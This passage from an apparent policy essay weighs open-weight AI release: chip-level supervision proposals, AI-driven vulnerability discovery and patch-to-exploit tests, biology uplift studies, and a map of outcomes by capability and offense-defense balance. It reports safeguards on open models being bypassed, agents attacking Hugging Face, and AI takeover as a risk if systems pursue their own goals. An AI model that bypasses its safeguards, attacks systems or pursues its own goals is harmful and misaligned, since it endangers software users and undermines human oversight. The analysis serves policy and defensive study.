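Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, raises a problem that Commey's model barely addresses. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to open-weight models won't stop using AI. Some will use it secretly, some will come to depend on foreign cloud companies, and others will turn to providers outside Western regulation. Restricting the models may therefore reduce what authorities can see of AI use more than it reduces the danger.

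He worries especially about countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. People elsewhere can still download a small model and adapt it to their language and laws. Without that option, they would have to send their data to a foreign provider.

Gomes offers evidence that restrictions push activity elsewhere. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run many of them on a home computer, where no provider can monitor their use.

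This evidence supports his conclusion only loosely, because none of it tests what happens when a developer withholds the weights of a new model. At roughly $25,000 each, the smuggled chips would number about 6,400, a tiny fraction of what a leading American company uses, so the controls may have been limiting supply even while smugglers evaded them. Employers couldn't see the surveyed employees' use of public tools, but the companies providing those tools often could.

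His argument also applies to release. A provider can no longer monitor a terrorist who moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one, and publishing more capable weights makes that move more attractive. Gomes accepts this, and says the open weights that give a country independence also let people remove safeguards. He thinks restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, but he objects to restriction without a supervised alternative.

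The alternative he proposes is to supervise the chips. New AI chips would contain tamper-resistant parts that can prove how someone is using them without revealing the data or the model. He suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as approved copies on chips that can verify them.
3. Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to do so.

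An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If a model runs only as an approved copy, people can download the file but still need permission to use it, and whoever grants permission has much of the power that a closed provider has now. Gomes recognizes that governments could misuse these controls to suppress research or cut off an opponent. He would require several parties to authorize any shutdown, with public logs, independent audits and rules that expire unless renewed. Chips without these mechanisms would keep working for years, so the system could do little at first about models already downloaded.

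## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, in computer security and in biology

When attackers and defenders have the same model, the outcome depends largely on how quickly each side can act on the model's answers. A software company can often send its users a repair within weeks of learning of a flaw, while a health ministry may wait a year for a vaccine after learning of a new virus.

### What early access did for defenders

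In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could, on its own, find software flaws and build exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). Anthropic withheld it from public sale and gave about 50 organizations early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. In June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

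Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed figures. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420.

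Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 Firefox flaws, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. People outside the company reported another 41 flaws, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older techniques. One flaw was 20 years old.

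The 271 flaws were real, but an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox has multiple layers of defense. Mozilla doesn't normally check whether each flaw would work in an attack. Its engineers also saw many of the models' attempts fail because a change to Firefox's design some years earlier had blocked a whole type of attack. They found this more rewarding than fixing more flaws one at a time.

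Firefox still had flaws after the spring. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in new code, but the stronger model probably also found flaws that weaker ones missed. If so, defenders have to search again whenever a better model appears, and an attacker who gets that model first has a new advantage.

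### Why repairs fall behind

Glasswing's other results are less encouraging. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

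Software maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The number is low partly because the count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and a few asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

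Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, business customers used an ordinary Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They could change their own software without first convincing a volunteer maintainer that the problem was real. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few volunteer projects have nearly that many people.

A better model helps defenders most when they already have staff to act on what it finds. A long list of new flaws may be of little use to an overworked volunteer, and may even be harmful if someone else can find the same flaws with an open-weight model.

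### What open-weight models can do for attackers

Attackers without access to Mythos Preview had to wait for a similar model, and open-weight models improved quickly over the summer of 2026. The most useful comparison comes from ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Models earn partial credit for partial exploits.

The score for Mythos Preview in the table below comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing centers. Z.AI reported the score for GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3*, and the scores for the two OpenAI models come from *a year to fix security*, by the programmer jyn.

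| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 100% |

Small differences mean little because the testers didn't all run the models the same way, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is much too large for this to explain. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

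Partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing any exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The best closed models completed such an exploit for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The joint assessment also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network was deliberately built with a route to the end and had no defenders, so an alert security team might well have stopped the one successful run.

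GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the model, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits on its own. Abdullahi (2026) reported the same result in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

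jyn notes Anthropic's financial motive for discouraging the use of open models but believes the company is right in this case. CAISI, which sells nothing, had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and, as Fasano and colleagues note, called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

The comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems to, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, and may not even need to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

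Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The first Glasswing partners therefore had that much of a head start over everyone else, and the 150 organizations that joined in June had less than three months.

GLM-5.3 is strongest at finding software flaws, which is some comfort for defenders. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed well behind the best closed models at building exploits. Defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them, while attackers also have to exploit them. Z.AI rated 1,097 of the 2,436 flaws the model found in real software as medium severity or worse, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). But GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2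 at building exploits, so the advantage for defenders may not last.

### How a published repair can help an attacker

A software patch protects only the computers that have installed it. The flaw remains on every other computer, and an attacker can learn about it from the published patch. Security researchers call the time between publication and installation the patch gap.

Firefox has about 200 million users, and Mozilla puts repairs in the browser's public source code before it sends users the new version. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do with this gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into an attack that could read files on a person's computer when they merely opened a web page. An attacker could, for example, use it to steal saved passwords.

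KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the attack worked against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing per version. In every case it also found and used a flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch told Mozilla about that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, which is good evidence that strong engineering still protects a well-funded product, although a better model might succeed.

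Closed models had shown the same ability a few months earlier. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models, with safeguards off, on flaws that already had published repairs. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The first took just under an hour, when the repaired version of Firefox was still 18 days away. These tests were easier than Epoch's because they used the engine alone rather than the whole browser. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits, for about $2,000 each, that gave an ordinary user full control of a Windows machine.

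This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, came 59 days after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant of 25 flaws that attackers exploited after a patch was out. The attackers needed a month or longer in 16 of those cases.

A computer is exposed from the day an exploit exists until its owner installs the repair. The table uses a simple calculation to show who loses most when an exploit takes one day to build instead of 30. The Windows and Firefox delays come from Xiao and colleagues, and the medical device is a hypothetical example.

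| System | Repair installed after | Days exposed, 30-day exploit | Days exposed, one-day exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows computers with managed updates | 11 days | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox, from public repair to new version | 19 days | 0 | 18 |
| A medical device with twice-yearly updates | 180 days | 150 | 179 |

People who installed patches promptly used to be safe from most of these attacks, but now they are exposed for a week or two each time. The device was already exposed for five months, so faster exploits add only about a fifth to that. The falling cost of attacks is a bigger concern for its owner. An attacker who had to pay a specialist for several weeks' work would choose a target worth the money. At $1,000 or $2,000 an attack, even a small clinic may be worth attacking.

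Early access for defenders makes this problem worse for a while. Attackers could use the 423 fixes Mozilla made in April to find weaknesses in older versions of Firefox. Mozilla was still right to make them, because attackers could have found many of the same flaws within months. But users then have to install the fixes faster than before.

### Who installs repairs late

Some organizations can't install security repairs quickly. Factories and power plants may stop their control systems only a few times a year. Medical devices often run software that only the manufacturer may change, and many connected household devices get no updates at all. Xiao and colleagues point out that such systems have historically suffered most from flaws with published repairs.

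jyn argues that installing repairs is now harder than finding or writing them, and lists hospitals, local governments, power companies and telephone networks among those most in need of help. Critical systems often require a technician on site, or a slow rollout to avoid an interruption. A repair to Linux does nothing for a power grid that still runs a 2012 version of Windows. jyn wants governments to pay for repairs and set deadlines for them, and warns that cheap scanning without this will produce "a heap of untriaged warnings".

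The slowest organizations need the most time to update their equipment, which is the strongest argument for delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking. It is also a reason not to expect much from a short delay. A water company that updates its equipment once a year gains nothing from a two-week delay, and perhaps not much from a five-month one.

Software companies can shorten the patch gap themselves. Mozilla, for example, moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Companies can also remove many flaws without having to find them, by rewriting important parts of their software in programming languages that rule out some kinds of flaw. In the long run this might favor defenders, because attackers can exploit only the flaws that remain. But rewriting takes years, and old equipment will still run the old software.

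### The defense of Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a rare example of defenders needing an open-weight model in an emergency. Hosted models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation because its records were full of attack commands. A filter can't use such commands to distinguish an attacker from someone investigating an attack.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model reconstructed the sequence of events, listed which passwords and access keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The list showed staff which keys to replace, although the model didn't stop the attack. Running the model itself also let Hugging Face analyze the attack without sending the stolen keys or the attackers' data outside the company.

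Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Anthropic has a program that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, and a company that had joined such a program in advance might not have needed GLM-5.2. A company that had made neither preparation would have been stuck. Running GLM-5.2 also requires powerful hardware and people who know how to use it. Hugging Face had both, but most victims don't.

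GLM-5.2 was useful here because it didn't refuse to work with attack code, which also makes it useful to attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run models could help with many tasks across the criminal economy, which has never depended on any single task.

### Real attacks with open-weight models

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that officials had received by email. The software, called LameHug, sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model, which wrote commands for gathering documents from infected computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the model through an online service rather than running it themselves, and its task was fairly simple.

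Another apparent case was an academic experiment. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to use AI, PromptLock, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it.

Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards within days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This shows interest, but not that anyone broke into a system.

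A short list of known attacks using open-weight models offers little reassurance. Many of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks are public because the provider of a hosted model found them in its records. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine leaves no such record. The victim sees an intrusion but often can't tell which model the attacker used, or whether they used one.

### What open-weight models may be able to do by mid-2027

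On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had defeated AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind at hacking, as AISI measured in July, one of them would do the same between April and July 2027. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in October, which would narrow the estimate to June or July. In September 2026, jyn expected a GLM model as good as GPT-6 Astra within a year.

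These dates are extrapolations and could be wrong. An open model might match the closed ones on short tests and still fail at long attacks. Moonshot has already started removing hacking data from its models, and the Chinese government could refuse to let the strongest ones be published. But Kimi K3 completed the easier network in July, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. Anyone responsible for a hospital or a power grid would be unwise to plan for a later date.

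### Why there is no patch for a virus

Most copies of Firefox install security fixes automatically, but no comparable method protects people from a new disease, even when scientists know exactly what causes it.

Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain and the United States authorized their first vaccine in December, eleven months after the sequence came out. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a single dose.

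Design took very little of this time. Researchers spent most of it testing the vaccines on tens of thousands of people and waiting to see who fell ill, and companies then had to make and deliver billions of doses. An AI model that designed vaccines in an hour would save only a few days. Models could help with other steps, such as planning trials or running factories, but people's bodies would still take weeks to respond to a vaccine.

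Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that may be slow against a disease that spreads quickly. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, about two million people will have caught the disease after 100 days. The total would be lower if people changed their behavior, as they probably would, but it could be higher if an attacker released the pathogen in several cities at once.

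Protective equipment is the closest thing to a general defense in biology because it works against diseases that nobody has identified yet, but someone has to buy it beforehand. In early 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion respirator masks in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that. Air filters and wastewater monitoring also work against unidentified diseases, but they take years to install widely, and they have to work everywhere because an attacker has to succeed only once.

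### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

Defenders' slowness would matter less if models gave attackers little help. The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of harmless tasks that together resemble work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet.

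The models made no clear difference. Four people with AI (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (nearly 7%). Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (meaning AI hindered people) to 2.6.

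Studies of written work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately as those without it. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high at planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people who had only the internet.

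In 2025, AI models helped novices far more with knowledge and planning than with practical skill. This fits what biologists often say, that much of their work relies on knacks that take months of practice to learn. The trial is reassuring about complete beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill, and weaker still about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. So few people finished the tasks that even a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

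Researchers have published less about how much open-weight models would help a novice. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But the model's knowledge is a better measure of the danger than its willingness to answer, and CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much GLM-5.2 would help an attacker.

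### Removing the knowledge before training

For this reason, some researchers would prefer that open-weight models never learn the most dangerous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about such weapons, but the filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of biology text related to such threats. This worked much less well than it did on models with earlier kinds of protection.

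Filtering does little against an attacker who already has the right documents, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the question or that it finds with a search tool. An attacker with more data and computing power than the researchers used might also restore the missing knowledge. The models were tiny compared with Kimi K3, and a very large model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

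Filtering also removes knowledge that a vaccine researcher may need. This seems acceptable for a model that anyone can download, because a laboratory could still use a hosted model with the knowledge left in. Filtering would do more harm in computer security, because far more people write software than work with dangerous viruses, and a model without knowledge of security flaws would write worse code and be no help in repairing it.

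### Materials, skill and DNA orders

People who think the biological risk is exaggerated reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The laboratory trial supports this, since about 95% of the participants with AI didn't complete even the core tasks.

Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to stop an attacker, and many compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But an attacker needs only one supplier that screens poorly. In a 2024 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Equipment for making DNA in one's own laboratory is also improving, and using it avoids suppliers' screening altogether.

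Screening software is one part of biological defense that people can update as quickly as a browser. In 2025, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann and colleagues) reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of known toxins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers used. The team told the software makers before publishing, and updated versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. A government could require every supplier to install such updates, which would be much cheaper than preparing for a pandemic.

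For now, these obstacles probably protect people better than any model's refusals do. But models are reducing one of them, the need for skill, and may do so faster as they learn to suggest what went wrong in an experiment from photographs of it. The other obstacles depend on governments and suppliers, who can strengthen them whether or not a model's weights are public.

### Repair, cost and lasting damage

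The two fields differ most in how fast defenders can repair a weakness. Before the study was public, Mozilla had already fixed the flaw that Epoch reported. In biology, the comparable repair is a vaccine, which took eleven months in the best case so far and then had to be given to people individually. If attackers and defenders get a better model on the same day, a software company can use it to search for flaws that night, but a vaccine maker still has to wait for a clinical trial.

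The difficulty and risk of carrying out an attack point the other way. An attack on Firefox costs about $1,000 in computing, and the attacker can try again the next day if it fails. A biological attack needs a laboratory and months of work, and a failed attempt may kill the attacker or alert the police. Open-weight models are therefore likely to lead to many more computer attacks but few more biological ones. Defenders of computer systems will lose often but can learn from each loss, whereas the world may not get that chance if it fails to stop one engineered pandemic.

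After a cyberattack, a company can usually restore stolen or scrambled files from a backup, replace its passwords and be working again within weeks. Some of the damage is permanent, since stolen secrets stay exposed and people may die if a hospital's systems or a city's power fail for long enough. An attack on many power grids at once could kill on a scale closer to a pandemic, but engineers can turn a grid back on, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has spread to every continent.

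## Which outcome prevails at which capability level and offense-defense balance

Publishing a model's weights might help prevent a dictatorship in one situation and help a mass murderer in another. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if their developers published the weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. Which danger is greater seems to depend mainly on what the best models can do, how far open-weight models trail them, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Nobody has measured how these factors combine, so any prediction of which danger is greater under given conditions relies on reasoning, and careful people could reach different conclusions.

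### How the balance changes as both sides do more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side gains when attackers and defenders both double their efforts. An invader can go around a wall that covers half a country's border, but a wall along the whole border is hard to get past, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first. France had this problem in 1940, when its Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border.

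Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a simple model of software flaws. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) of the attacker's flaws still work. The table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column departs from the model by assuming that only half of the repairs reach users' machines.

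| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker | Usable if half the repairs reach users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

As attackers and defenders both search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once both search thoroughly, the advantage shifts to the defender, who has already found nearly every flaw the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it where a defender can stop any line of attack by covering it fully and has enough resources to cover them all.

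Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship's interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough of them to surround it. If each interceptor hits its target 80% of the time, then on average 2 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100.

The pattern can fail for software too. If no more than half of all repairs reach users, attackers gain from every increase in searching, as the last column of the table shows. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that defenders benefit in the end only if companies invest in defense. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is rarely true of software in use. But two people who search with the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that this overlap helps the defender. The pattern therefore seems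 plausible for a browser that updates itself and doubtful for hospital equipment that nobody updates.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. Biology looks more like missile defense if every possible pathogen counts as a separate line of attack, since nobody can prepare a vaccine for each. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defenders have better prospects if they protect the routes into the body instead. A country with enough air filters and masks might eventually reach the point where further investment favors defense, though no country is close to it.

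"Offense" and "defense" are crude categories. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can refer to how much damage an attack does, how hard it is, or how tempting it is to launch, and suggests that an overall verdict may not be very useful. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two armed states and finds that a moderate advantage for offense is worse than a large one, because with a moderate advantage states spend heavily on weapons and still fight big wars. Here, the balance favors offense if attackers who get a model on the same day as defenders can do lasting damage before the defenders can respond.

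### The map

The map has three capability levels, which describe the best closed model:

- A skilled assistant helps people who already know roughly what they are doing, and needs them to plan and check its work.
- An autonomous expert can do expert work in dangerous fields, such as hacking or virology, without such help.
- A general automator can take over AI research and most other work.

Open-weight models reach the level of closed models within a few months if the capability gap is small, but are still a level below if it is large.

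Under closure, all developers keep such models' weights private. If the gap is small, several developers still have strong models, because companies that would have published theirs can keep using them. If the gap is large, only one or two developers have strong models.

Each entry is the likeliest end state if the conditions last for some years and AI systems mostly do what their holders want.

| Best closed model | Gap | Balance favors | Wide release | Closure |
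|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled assistant | either | either | Balanced control | Balanced control |
| Autonomous expert | small | defense | Balanced control | Balanced control, less secure |
| Autonomous expert | small | offense | Misuse catastrophe | Balanced control, less secure |
| Autonomous expert | large | defense | Balanced control | Balanced control |
| Autonomous expert | large | offense | Balanced control, until open models catch up | Balanced control |
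| General automator | small | defense | Uncontrolled competition | Concentrated control |
| General automator | small | offense | Misuse catastrophe | Concentrated control |
| General automator | large | defense | Concentrated control | Concentrated control |
| General automator | large | offense | Misuse catastrophe, then concentrated control | Concentrated control |

Different domains fall in different rows. Open-weight models are already close to performing as autonomous experts in hacking, while the evidence on biology is much thinner.

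In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, sorted eight scenarios by how centralized AI development is and which countries gain from it. They chose the scenarios for their impact and did not claim that these were the most probable. Their "Wild Frontier" scenario, in which development is decentralized and both the United States and its adversaries lose power, resembles uncontrolled competition. They also included two scenarios in which development halts, a possibility that the table omits.

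### Assistants and autonomous experts

While AI is only a skilled assistant, balanced control is likely whether or not developers release model weights. Someone planning a coup still needs soldiers and officials, and someone planning a massacre still needs practical skill and materials. A large capability gap between closed and open models may raise prices, and a balance that favors offense may lead to more crime, but neither seems enough to change who holds power. The decision to release weights then depends mostly on cost, privacy and independence, and the case for release is strong.

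The offense-defense balance matters much more once models are autonomous experts. When the gap is small and the balance favors defense, wide release lets a parliament or a hospital find and repair its own weaknesses, and no provider can take the model away. Under closure, several companies and governments can still check one another, but everyone else depends on their permission. Control is balanced in both cases but more secure with release, which makes this the clearest case for open weights on the map.

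If the gap is small and the balance favors offense, wide release gives every determined attacker expert help while defenders need months or years to respond, so a catastrophe will probably happen eventually.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small disaster would come first and governments would panic and ban open weights. It notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents not involving states is zero. But it concedes that the small disaster might never come, because such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast. A ban also could not recall copies already downloaded, so it would work only if the model used in the small disaster was too weak to cause a large one.

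Keeping model weights closed avoids this outcome only as long as no one steals them and no developer decides to publish.

When open-weight models are far behind the leader's, they are still only assistants. They neither give attackers expert help nor provide much of a check on the leader, so release and closure have similar outcomes. If the balance favors offense, the leader has an exclusive weapon, but that does not guarantee concentrated control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A leader whose AI cannot replace soldiers and civil servants still depends on them. Release in this case only postpones the danger until open models catch up. If the balance favors defense, the leader's advantage is smaller still, because others can protect themselves with weaker models.

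### When AI can automate research and most work

Once AI can do most work, people can no longer restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate, so the number of others with comparable systems matters far more. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group gains control of the future. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can stay close to the lead.

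Openness also makes a "singleton" less likely, Bostrom's term for a world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the top, which could be a dictator or a democratic world government. He saw the lower likelihood as a possible loss, because without a singleton the world may have no way to stop a dangerous race.

Bostrom worried most about the race between developers. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test safety controls after the rest of its AI is finished. It can take the time if it has a year's lead, but with a three-month lead it would fall behind someone less careful. A developer with a small lead would have the same problem if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one goes ahead without the safety controls, and the harder it is for all of them to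 agree to wait.

Bostrom also argued that openness could calm the race, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. But this reassurance is weak if a company can reverse its policy of openness, as Meta did when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model after people had come to rely on its open ones. Bostrom tentatively concluded that tighter competition would probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe overall.

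Bostrom was writing mainly about published code and scientific ideas, which do more than weights alone to help others build the next model. As Astral Codex Ten points out, people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it. That will change when models can do AI research, because a downloaded copy will then be able to do the work of a research team, limited mainly by how many chips its holder has. Bostrom expected power in such a world to go to governments and those who are already wealthy, because they can control or buy computing power.

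If the gap is small and the balance favors defense, wide release keeps anyone from overriding everyone else, because the others can protect themselves. But each holder gains by automating faster and none can safely pause alone, so uncontrolled competition is the most likely result. This is probably the most disputable entry on the map. Someone who trusts governments to make and enforce agreements in time would enter "balanced control" instead, and release would then clearly be the better policy.

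If model weights stay closed under the same conditions, a few developers have machines that can replace anyone who might refuse an order. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the US government could take control of most of it. Chinese developers would be an obstacle to this, but they have far fewer chips. Concentrated control therefore seems more likely than a lasting balance of power.

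If the gap is small and the balance favors offense, wide release does even more harm than it would with autonomous experts. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many people had it, one of them would eventually release it through malice, blackmail, war or accident. Keeping models closed again concentrates control, but more people would accept this because it might be the only way to keep the weapon scarce.

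When the balance favors defense, a large capability gap leads to concentrated control under either policy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can) becomes a de facto world government. Expert-level open-weight models would help other countries protect their networks, which might slow such a project, but would not let them match an opponent whose machines did most of the world's work.

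All these entries assume obedient systems. If general automators pursue goals of their own, AI takeover becomes the likeliest outcome in every row at this level. Astral Codex Ten argues that open weights add only a limited amount to this risk, because developers of closed models would have about six months to warn others and prepare. But that holds only if the closed models are safe and stay ahead, and a six-month pause would use up their lead. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, an online post, argues that open models may become much riskier if the leading developers slow down.

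### When release fails twice

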